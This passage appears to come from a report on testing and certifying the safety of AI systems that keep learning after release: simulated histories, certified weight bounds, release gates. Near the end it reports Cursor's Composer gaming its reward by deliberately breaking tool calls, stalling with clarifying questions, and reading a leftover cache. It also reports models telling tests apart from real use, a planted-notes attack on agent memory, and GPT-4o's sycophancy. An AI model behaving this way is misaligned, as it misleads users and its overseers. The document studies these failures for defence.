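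In their November 2026 framework, the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They ask developers to consider a whole distribution of modified versions, including models that others have compressed or merged with another model. Tools for this are still developing. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks and measures how harmful a model becomes after each one and how useful it remains. Usefulness matters because a model that complies with every request but answers badly poses less danger. Casper and colleagues still list such testing among the field's open problems. They also expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the attack harder.

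Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot left out material on cyberattacks before it published the model's weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. To learn how much of the lost skill an attacker could restore, evaluators would have to retrain the published weights on hacking material and repeat the test.

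### Simulated histories

To find out how refusals and other tendencies change in typical use, evaluators need to imitate that use. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a "trajectory elicitation sandbox", a test environment in which copies of a system go through long series of sessions and learn from them as they would after release.

Evaluators might create several hundred copies of CodeBot and have each work for a different simulated team. After every ten sessions, they would save each copy's state, switch off its learning so that the test does not change it, and measure its capabilities and tendencies. They would then restore the saved state and continue.

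The inputs can come from three sources. Evaluators can write them in advance, which makes it easy to compare conditions or imitate an attack. Simulated users can react to what CodeBot does, so that its mistakes affect later requests. CodeBot can also choose its own next task, if the product allows it, but a system that recognises the sandbox might then avoid the experiences that would change it most.

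Evaluators also have to decide how often to pause and test. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested small models after every update and found sharp drops in performance just after the training task changed. Widely spaced tests can miss such drops. The histories have to be long enough too, since Shao and colleagues' customer service agent became unsafe only after a long stable period.

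*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying conditions such as the order of a user's disclosures, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. It says simulated users can show whether a system keeps repeating a risky pattern, but warns that a simulated user's distress or dependence is not evidence about real people.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would then use the recorded histories to train a monitor that predicts how a system's behaviour will change. One training example might contain CodeBot's state after session 20, its inputs in sessions 21 to 40, and its measured refusal rate after session 40. From many such examples, the monitor learns to estimate the refusal rate given the state and inputs. After release, it could warn a developer, in time to intervene, that a particular team's CodeBot will probably refuse less often within 20 sessions.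 It would also report the forecast's uncertainty. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working example, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes within a single conversation as evidence accumulates in its context.

Forecasting across many sessions is harder, because the monitor also has to predict how users will respond to CodeBot's answers.

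### What 300 clean histories establish

Suppose evaluators run 300 independent histories of CodeBot, each covering a simulated year, and find no failures. By the rule for clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. If a million teams use CodeBot, 10,000 could end up with a failing assistant without contradicting the test result. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean histories.

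Pausing more often does not lower the bound. Fifty tests in each history would give 15,000 measurements but still only 300 independent histories, because the measurements from one copy depend on the same earlier events. The bound also assumes that the simulated teams are a random sample of the real ones, and it covers only the simulated year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise rejects one-time approval for AI agents and calls for reassessment while they operate.

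### When small differences grow

A monitor can forecast well only if systems in nearly the same state, with nearly the same experience, go on to behave similarly. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that they may not. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere well, but long-range forecasts fail because tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow large.

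If the error starts at δ₀ and the growth rate is λ per session, the error after n sessions is

δₙ = δ₀ · e^(λn)

Suppose λ is 0.5, a figure invented for illustration. An initial error of 0.000001 then grows by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, in each session. It reaches 0.1, a 100,000-fold increase, after ln(100,000)/0.5, or about 23 sessions. Measuring the initial state 1,000 times more precisely would add ln(1,000)/0.5, or about 14 sessions, while halving λ would add about 23. A developer who can choose the update rule may therefore gain more by making it less sensitive than by measuring the state more precisely.

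This could happen in CodeBot if a small difference in the wording of one note changed which notes the software retrieves, which would change CodeBot's next answer and therefore the next note. Randomness in the answers would not remove the problem, because random systems can amplify small differences too. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine how fast such differences actually grow.

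Sensitivity weakens some claims less than others. Two copies of CodeBot may have very different notes and still both refuse to write malware. The bound from 300 histories also still holds, because it concerns the share of copies that fail and doesn't require predicting which ones will.

### When habits reinforce themselves

The other obstacle is that a system may have several *attractors*, patterns it approaches and stays in. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin. A Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores several patterns, settles into a stored pattern when it starts near one. A tester who starts it only near one pattern will never see the others.

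Stored memory could produce the same effect. Suppose CodeBot keeps notes on whether to run the integration tests before merging code, and rewrites them every week. Each note is either "run" or "skip". To write each new note, CodeBot draws three old notes at random and copies the majority. If a share p of the notes are "skip", the expected share a week later is 3p² − 2p³. The table shows two teams under this invented rule.

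| Week | "Skip" notes, first team | "Skip" notes, second team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 28% | 72% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

If every simulated team starts below 50%, CodeBot will almost always end up running the tests, and simulating more histories of the same kind will not reveal the other outcome. An attacker who can plant notes needs to push the share above 50% only once. After that, the habit of skipping the tests sustains itself and may last long after the attacker has gone. Users can also strengthen it, for example by giving better ratings when code merges quickly.

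Pacchiardi and colleagues think similar traps are plausible at every level of adaptation, since a long conversation can lock in a way of behaving and training can converge to many different solutions. They argue mostly by analogy with simpler systems. The agent that began to associate refunds with high ratings may be a real instance, but one agent's logs are not enough to establish how common such patterns are. A system can also have one obstacle without the other, as in the notes example, which has two attractors but no chaos.

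### Objections to simulated histories

One could object that developers already do this when they fine-tune and attack their models before release. OpenAI's study partly supports this objection, since it tested states that the released model had not yet reached. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that current practice does not use information about a particular deployment, such as what one team's CodeBot has experienced so far. This is a good argument for the monitor but a weaker one for the sandbox, which extends existing methods to longer and more ordinary histories.

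Others would test the system thoroughly after each learning step, as engineers do in traditional online learning. That works for a system with a few well-defined tasks, but a general-purpose assistant has far more tasks to test, and often a separate state for each user.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep filters that block harmful outputs but not rely on them alone, because they expect the filters to miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late. They accept that testing is harder because users can build new agents around any model, but they do not conclude that thorough testing is hopeless. They argue that such agents adapt too, so evaluators need to study how they change.

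Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that it may be impossible for any general-purpose learning system to avoid chaos and multiple attractors, and say that only experiments can settle the question. If so, forecasts would become unreliable beyond a short horizon, but developers could still use a sandbox to estimate how often failures occur among histories like those sampled. They could also limit how much experience a system accumulates, for example by clearing CodeBot's memory before forecasts become unreliable.

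### What benchmarks of learning measure

Several benchmarks already test AI systems on long series of related tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) covers six fields, including software engineering and the forecasting of disease outbreaks. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

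To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues also run each system without its earlier experience. They define the normalised gain as

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

For example, a system that scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. None of the dedicated memory systems matched it, and some systems kept repeating early mistakes despite feedback. Each run contains only tens of tasks, and no system in the study updated its weights.

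The scores measure efficiency, accuracy and profit, so a system could show a large gain while becoming less safe, much as the self-modifying agents in SEABench did. The method could also measure safety if evaluators replaced the task score with a refusal rate and compared the same system with and without its experience.

Other benchmarks from 2026 also focus on improvement. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) gives agents five series of 100 tasks and checks whether skills they write down during early tasks help them with later ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) runs a similar test with 120 series of assignments from 89 professional roles, and *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses successive machine learning research projects.

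*ContinualDrive* (2026) comes closer to a safety test. It evaluates a series of weight updates to a self-driving car's path-planning software, comparing each new version with the starting checkpoint. It also repeats the training with a different random seed to separate the effect of update order from ordinary variation. It reports overall performance, the worst stage in the series, and the number of cases in which an updated planner does worse than the original. An average could hide such cases, because a planner can improve on most roads while beginning to fail at a junction it used to handle.

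## Proving in advance that updates stay within safe bounds

A sandbox covers only the states that evaluators produce in it, but a proof can cover a whole region of states, including ones nobody has produced, as long as every update stays inside that region. The limit on the valve model's weights worked this way, but that model had no layers. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks. Before release, engineers compute a region around the tested weights in which every model meets a stated standard. After release, software pulls back any update that would leave the region, so the engineers do not need to know what the model will learn.

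### What counts as a safe update

Let θ be the model's weights and D′ the data it learns from after release. The update rule proposes a change u(θ, D′), which gives the new weights θ + u(θ, D′). A function φ(θ, x, y) scores the model's answer to the input x when the right answer is y, and lower scores are better. For a classifier, φ can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The update rule is *δ-safe* if

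for every D′: E[φ(θ + u(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

Here E is the average over the old task, meaning the distribution of inputs and answers on which engineers certified the model. If δ is 0.05, no new data can push the error rate on the old task above 5%.

"Every D′" includes data that an attacker has chosen. It also includes the empty dataset, so the released model must already meet the standard. The definition does not require the model to learn anything, so a rule that never changes the weights of a good enough model is δ-safe.

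To allow some learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a *locally invariant domain* as a connected set T of possible weights that contains θ and in which every choice of weights has an average score of at most δ. Any update rule becomes δ-safe if software replaces each proposed result outside T with the nearest point in T, an operation called projection.

The weights lie in T at release, and projection keeps them there under any update rule, which gives a lasting certificate the invariant it needs. Developers can therefore switch to a new training method without a new proof. One proposed use is in medical devices, for which American regulators can accept certain updates in advance.

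### A classifier with two weights

The simplest useful domain is a box, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. Projection then sets any weight outside its limits to the nearest limit, which is called clipping.

Suppose a classifier has weights (2, −1), so it computes 2x₁ − x₂ and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. The correct output is "yes" for the point (1, 0.5) and "no" for (0.5, 2). Their scores are 1.5 and −1, so the classifier gets both right, with margins of 1.5 and 1.

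If each weight can move by up to r in either direction, the worst-case margin falls to 1.5 − 1.5r for the "yes" point and 1 − 2.5r for the "no" point. Both margins remain positive for every r below 0.4.

With r set at 0.39, the first weight can range from 1.61 to 2.39 and the second from −1.39 to −0.61. If training produces the weights (2.6, −0.9), the software clips them to (2.39, −0.9). The original weights were already safe, since they give scores of 2.15 and −0.5, both correct. The box contains only some of the safe weights, so clipping discards part of what the model would have learned whenever training produces safe weights outside it.

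A different box would have avoided this loss. If the first weight can move by up to 0.99 and the second by up to 0.24, the margins are still at least 0.39 and 0.025. This box has more than 1.5 times the area of the square box and contains (2.6, −0.9). However, it excludes (2, −1.3), which is in the square box and also classifies both points correctly. The better choice depends on what the model will need to learn.

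Each new task adds its own limits. Suppose the model, now at (2.39, −0.9), learns a new task whose certified box runs from 2.1 to 2.7 for the first weight and from −1.1 to −0.7 for the second. To protect both tasks, later updates must stay where this box overlaps the earlier square box, so the first weight can range only from 2.1 to 2.39. Adding more tasks can only shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged.

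### How software finds a box

In a network with several layers, software can find the worst case with *interval bound propagation*. The method replaces each weight with a range and multiplies the input by these ranges to get a range for every unit in the first layer. It then applies the layer's activation function to both ends of each range and repeats the process for each remaining layer. This works for any activation function that never decreases.

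The result is a range for the score of each possible answer. If the lowest score for the right answer is above the highest score for any other answer, all the models in the box classify that example correctly. The calculation takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

The ranges include every value that can occur, but they can be too wide. Suppose a unit has a value between 0.9 and 1.1, the next layer copies it into two units, and a later layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, this excess width accumulates.

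The method also takes the worst case separately for each example. In the two-weight classifier with r = 1.2, some weights in the box get the "yes" point wrong and others get the "no" point wrong, but none get both wrong. The true worst accuracy is therefore 50%, while the certified accuracy is 0%.

To find a large box that meets the standard, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a primal-dual search based on the quantity

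L(α, λ) = size(α) + λ(δ − s(α))

where α lists the limits of the box and s(α) is the average worst-case score from interval bound propagation. The number λ, which is never negative, acts as a price for exceeding δ. The search alternates between two steps. It adjusts the limits to increase L, and then raises λ if the box breaks the standard or lowers λ if there is room to spare.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so it can't guide the search, which instead uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The search may stop at a box that slightly breaks the standard, so software checks the finished box against the actual accuracy before issuing a certificate. A bad search can therefore produce a uselessly small box but not a false certificate. SafeJIT similarly uses guards to check the guesses from its unverified loop analysis.

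A smaller box is often more useful than the largest one. In tests on handwritten digits, the boxes that left the most room to learn the next digits appeared early in the search. After that, the boxes grew mainly along weights that hardly affected the output, while the important weights remained almost fixed. The software therefore saves several boxes during the search. For each update, it can use the box nearest to the proposed update or the one that gives the best results on the new data.

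Knowing something about the next task helps much more. In one test, a network that had learned two digits reached an average accuracy of only 20% on the next two when its weights had to stay inside an ordinary box. It reached 73% when a sample of the new digits was used to identify which weights needed more room to change. The best method of choosing those weights without a sample reached 39%, and its results varied widely between runs. Developers of a medical scanner may be able to supply such a sample before release, but developers of a general assistant know much less about what users will teach it.

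### From a sample to the whole task

The definition of a δ-safe rule concerns every input the old task could produce, but engineers have only a sample of N examples. They therefore need an allowance for sampling error. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where β is the accepted chance that the sample misleads them. For 95% confidence, β is 0.05. With 1,000 examples, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points, so a promise of 90% accuracy requires a certified accuracy of 93.9% on the sample. With 10,000 examples, it falls to 1.2 points.

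A single allowance covers every model in the box because interval bound propagation has already computed the worst case for each example. But this reasoning holds only if the examples played no part in choosing the box. Otherwise, the box may suit those examples better than the task as a whole. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for examples held out from training, yet the pseudocode for their experiments uses the same data to train the network and to find the box. A developer who wanted the full guarantee would need to compute the final certificate on fresh examples.

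### Experiments with digits, photographs and text

An earlier system, InterContiNet, trained networks inside certified boxes. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which starts with a wide box and shrinks it until a chosen share of the model's correct answers would remain correct for any weights inside it. In one experiment, a network classified pictures of clothing with 95.3% accuracy after its first task. With the share set at 95%, later training could not reduce that accuracy below about 90.5% (95% of 95.3%).

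With the share set at 5%, the guaranteed accuracy on the first task fell below 5%, but the measured accuracy stayed above 90%. A low guaranteed accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of actual accuracy. InterContiNet's guarantees also apply only to the training examples, with no allowance for sampling error.

The same researchers divided the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another. The table shows its average accuracy, in percent, after training on all five pairs. In the easiest version, the network is given the pair each image comes from. In the other versions, it must either choose between two classes without this information or identify the digit from all ten.

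| Training method | Pair known | Two classes, pair unknown | All ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, without protection | 96.3 | 64.6 | 19.0 |
| InterContiNet | 98.9 | 77.8 | 40.7 |
| Best method without a guarantee | 97.0 | 84.4 | 49.4 |
| All pairs at once | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.5 |

InterContiNet did worse than the best method without a guarantee on the two harder versions, but both methods fell far short of a network trained on all the digits together. Most of the shortfall came from learning in sequence without access to old data rather than from the guarantee.

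Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran similar tests with a small network and random pairs of digits. Their method performed about as well as the methods without guarantees when the network had to identify any digit it had learned so far. They found that InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse, leaving almost no room for learning, although Wołczyk and colleagues had seen networks continue to learn through 20 tasks. Training on two pairs took an average of 43 seconds with the new method, including 13 seconds to find the box, compared with 70 seconds for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

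Keeping some old examples made the method considerably more accurate on the harder tests. When the weights ran out of room to change within the existing box, the software could use those examples to compute a new box around the current weights. An old box is centred on the network's weights at the end of an earlier task, so it may leave little room in the direction the weights need to move next.

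In the tests with photographs, the network first learned one pair of classes, such as cats and trucks. After that, only the small classifier at its end could change. In the tests with text, the adaptable part was even smaller, a single linear layer. Language models from companies including OpenAI and Alibaba turned each text into a list of numbers, which the layer used to detect hate speech. The researchers trained the layer on one collection of online comments and then updated it on five others.

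The certificates guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original comments, though performance on the new comments was sometimes slightly lower than with unrestricted training. The method gave similar results when used to extend an English sentiment classifier to other languages.

The language models never changed in these experiments. The certificates covered only a linear layer, a larger version of the classifier with two weights. Interval arithmetic is exact for each example in such a layer, so the results do not show that the method can certify changes to a language model's own weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that, in a deep network, widening ranges can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. The certificate would still be valid, but the model could learn only in its last layers.

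### An agent that must remember where the holes were

A certificate can also cover each situation individually instead of an average, if the situations are few enough to list. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses locally invariant domains for agents trained by reinforcement learning. In its Frozen Lake test, an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. It then learns to cross a second lake with holes in different places.

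Engineers supply a rule that labels each action in each position as safe or unsafe. For example, a step toward a neighbouring hole is unsafe. The software lists all the positions where a wrong move could put the agent in a hole, then finds a box of weights within which the agent's preferred action is safe at all of these positions. While the agent learns the second lake, the software clips the agent's weights after each training step to keep them inside the box.

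To find the box, the software adds up the probabilities that the agent gives to safe actions. If k actions are safe and their total probability is above k/(k + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(k + 1). All the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the preferred action must be safe. With two safe actions, the total must exceed 2/3. A lower total may not be enough. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe total is 0.61 but the preferred action is unsafe.

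In a similar test, Poisoned Apple, an agent must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. The table shows how agents behaved when the researchers returned them to the original lake or apple field. The "soft penalty" discourages changes to important weights but does not forbid them.

| Result in the original environment | No restriction | Soft penalty | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: dangerous positions with a safe choice | 88% | 94% | 100% |
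| Frozen Lake: runs without an unsafe action | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: dangerous situations with a safe choice | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: runs without an unsafe action | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Poisoned Apple, the unrestricted agents made the wrong choice in 7% of dangerous situations, but they never reached those situations on their usual routes. An evaluator who watched only ordinary runs would have missed these errors. SafeAdapt's proof covers those situations because it does not depend on where the agent usually goes.

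All three methods learned the new lake perfectly on the small grid. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt's success rate on the new lake averaged 88%, compared with 100% for unrestricted training. But the unrestricted agents chose safely in only 49% of the dangerous positions on the old lake, while SafeAdapt's agents again chose safely in all of them.

The proof covers only the old environment. It does not show that the agent will avoid the holes in the new lake, which the agent has to learn about through training. It also does not show that the agent can still perform its original task well. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's average reward in the original field fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training.

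SafeAdapt also requires a complete list of states, at least one safe action in each, and an agent that always takes its preferred action. A language model has too many possible contexts to list. It also usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so an unlikely unsafe token can still appear.

### What a box around the weights leaves open

Suppose engineers found such a box for CodeBot and certified that, after any update, CodeBot would wrongly comply with at most 2% of malware requests drawn from January's distribution. If 2% of those requests concern ransomware, an update could make CodeBot comply with every ransomware request and still meet the standard. Engineers could prevent this by setting a separate limit for ransomware, but they would have to think of doing so and collect enough examples.

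The certificate is an average over a test distribution, so it does not cover new kinds of request. It covers changes to the context and stored memory only if engineers include representative conversations and notes in their sample of inputs. If CodeBot later gets a tool that can publish code, a certificate about its answers would not show that it uses the tool safely.

The standard is harder to define for a language model than for a classifier. A classifier chooses from a short list of answers, so software can compare their scores. A chatbot writes a long series of tokens, each of which affects the next, and someone must decide whether the complete reply is harmful. Interval bound propagation would need a formula for that decision and useful bounds on every step before it.

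### Calculating where training can lead

Engineers can also leave the update rule unchanged and calculate which weights it could produce. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) defines a set that contains every result training could produce if someone replaced up to k of the n training examples. If that whole set lies inside a safe region, engineers don't need to clip the updates. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats training as a series of partly random steps and tries to certify the probability that the final weights stay in a safe set when an attacker alters the data by a limited amount.

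For CodeBot, k might be the number of ratings that hostile users could submit. But the calculation starts from a known dataset, and nobody has users' later ratings before release. To cover any possible ratings, k would have to equal n, and the resulting set would probably be too large to fit inside a safe region. This approach therefore suits a developer who has already collected data and wants to know how much damage a few bad examples could do.

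### Attempts with whole language models

For language models, researchers have mostly tried to restrict updates without proving that the restrictions preserve safety. Many use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, a method that compares a model's weights before and after safety training. It treats the difference as a "safety subspace", a set of directions in which the weights can move. If a LoRA update differs too much from its projection onto this subspace, SafeLoRA uses the projection instead.

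The operation resembles projection onto a locally invariant domain, but nobody has shown that every model in the subspace is safe. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) identifies one way restricting the direction of updates can fail. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may at first move the weights only in directions that do not affect safety, but the paper proves that, under a condition on the model's geometry and the task, later steps leave those directions and safety declines. A certified box avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to every point inside, whatever path training takes.

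Researchers have also tried to find the weights responsible for safety and freeze them. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of finding such "safety regions" in models with up to 13 billion weights. They ran each method with ten sets of harmful requests. If a model had one definite safety region, all ten sets should have led to it.

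They could not reproduce the results of one method, which looks for whole layers. For the other three, they divided the number of components that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. The result was mostly between 28% and 72%, but never above 37% after they removed components that also mattered for harmless requests. This measure is strict, since a component missing from just one region doesn't count as shared. But a developer who froze the region found with one set of requests would leave unfrozen many components that another set would have marked as important.

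Earlier studies also disagree about whether freezing these regions works. Li and colleagues cite two that found it preserved safety during fine-tuning and one that found it did not stop attacks. They suggest that other parts of a network may take over the function of a frozen region. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricting only the weights is not enough, because safety can also decline through changes in the model's activations, the values it computes while processing an input.

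*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) comes closer to a proof for a whole language model. The method uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much a system's behaviour can change when its weights move by a given distance. If the behaviour is a margin m away from being unsafe, any update that moves the weights by less than m/L is safe. In the two-weight example, 2.5 served as L for the "no" point. That point had a margin of 1, so each weight could move by up to 1/2.5, or 0.4.

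Scrivens tested this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019, using a LoRA update with 147,456 adjustable numbers. The check accepted about 35% of the safe updates and no unsafe ones, but this guarantee holds only if Scrivens's estimates of the Lipschitz constants are high enough. With calculated bounds instead of estimates, the guarantee was unconditional but only covered updates with at most 17,408 adjustable numbers. The theory also assumes that each set of weights is definitely safe or unsafe, and nobody has a formal test for whether a model is honest or would help criminals.

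Scrivens argues that proofs are needed because a fallible classifier cannot approve updates indefinitely. If the classifier cannot fully distinguish safe updates from unsafe ones, it can reduce the risk of accepting an unsafe update only by rejecting more safe ones. In one calculation, the chances of accepting an unsafe update at each step must add up to no more than 1 over a million steps. The best possible classifier would then accept about 87 of a million safe updates, while a proof-based check would accept about 500,000. However, a check that accepts updates only within a fixed distance of the released weights also limits how much the system can learn in total, no matter how many updates it accepts. To move beyond that distance, the system would need a new proof around its new weights.

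Even with a valid safe region, users would have to trust the developer to keep updates inside it. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose certificates showing that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only in permitted ways, such as by a limited amount or in a limited number of weights. These certificates cover the size and form of the change, not its effect on behaviour. But if someone had already proved that all such changes were safe, an outsider could use a certificate to confirm that the proof applied to the new model.

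### The Gödel machine

The extreme case of this approach is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. This program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own code and its goal, measured as expected future reward. While one part of the program works on its current task, another searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected reward than keeping the present one. Keeping the present program includes the option of continuing to search, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better rewrite is not worthwhile. Once the machine finds such a proof, it switches. The new program may include a different method of searching for proofs.

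A Gödel machine has to meet a much stronger requirement than a δ-safe update does, because it must predict how its own rewrite will affect everything its utility function measures. A locally invariant domain guarantees only that an update preserves one old property, not that the update is an improvement.

The main practical obstacle is that nobody can write suitable axioms for most real environments. To prove that a change would make CodeBot more useful, the machine would need a formal account of what developers will ask for and how they will react to the answers. If that account were wrong, the machine could still approve a harmful rewrite on the basis of a correct proof. Ebner's first proof of SafeJIT missed two bugs because of false assumptions about a computer, which is far easier to describe than a software team.

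Searching for proofs has also taken enormous effort. AI agents can now write proofs the length of SafeJIT's, so this is becoming less of an obstacle. But SafeJIT's proof is about crashes in a small program. Proving that new weights will be more useful would require reasoning about billions of numbers with no readable structure, and about the people who use the system.

Some limits would remain even with unlimited computing power. By Gödel's incompleteness theorems, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine may therefore miss beneficial rewrites because it cannot prove their benefit from its axioms. Such axioms also cannot prove their own consistency. The machine therefore cannot establish in general that everything proved from them is true, which makes it hard to approve a successor that will rewrite itself using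 the same axioms.

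## Testing every update before users receive it

No proof yet covers ordinary updates to a large language model's weights, but a developer can still require each new version to pass a set of tests, called a release gate, before serving it. If the gate caught every update that lacked the certified property, it would satisfy the induction requirement, because the developer would discard those updates. But a gate for an AI system usually tests only a sample of tasks, whereas translation validation compares the generated code with its source program.

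### A new version every five hours

Composer is a coding agent in the code editor Cursor. It reads and edits a user's files, runs commands and answers questions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. Users work with the current checkpoint, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
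3. The training system uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, which gives a new checkpoint.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint against its test suites to look for significant drops in performance.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle begins again.

A cycle takes about five hours. Keeping it short helps training, because feedback on an old version is less reliable for improving a new one. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but a user is much harder to simulate than a computer.

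Cursor measured the benefit with A/B tests, which give some users one version and other users another. With the updated Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many updates these figures cover. The figures also reflect only what users noticed, and a user may keep an edit that contains a security hole and never complain.

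Composer also learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work. One relied on Cursor's practice of discarding any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, so the failure never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as bad outcomes. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company noticed the problem.

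The other trick was to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it never wrote. Asking a question is sometimes the right thing to do, but it was becoming a way to avoid work. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. Without the change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

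Jackson and colleagues do not say that the test suites caught either trick. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users who want their work done will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

### What Cursor's tests measure

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes CursorBench, the test suite Jackson and colleagues mention. Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. In a typical task, the agent gets a short bug report and must find the cause in a large body of code. The team measures whether the solution works, how good the code is, how efficiently the agent worked and how it behaved towards the user.

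Smaller suites test how Composer handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, writes code and comments, and responds to interruptions. Another checks that it does not edit files when the user has only asked a question. Because that suite penalizes unwanted edits, a model that had become too reluctant to edit, as with the clarifying-question trick, might even score better on it.

None of these suites tests whether Composer refuses to write malware, or whether it ignores malicious instructions hidden in a file. Cursor may run such tests without describing them, but passing the published tests is mainly evidence that an update has not made Composer worse at programming or more annoying to work with.

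Even a good test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Composer 2's research lead Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in it. Cursor reduces the differences between the two environments by testing with a copy of the software that users have, but the model could still recognise the tasks as artificial.

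It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle that Jackson and colleagues described. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). In early December, Cursor's *Composer* page still offered a later model, Composer 2.5, and listed the post on real-time training among its announcements, but *Introducing Composer 2.5* does not mention real-time training. Cursor found more cheating while training that model on artificial tasks. In one case, Composer recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. AI-based monitoring tools helped Cursor find and diagnose these cases.

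### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Users do not object to every fault. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

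The results of OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who talked with the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and launched the update.

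The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

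This weakens the argument that users will expose cheating, because the people judging the model were the same people whose approval had trained it. Users may well notice an agent that avoids work, but a model that tells them their plan is excellent can get good ratings and win an A/B test.

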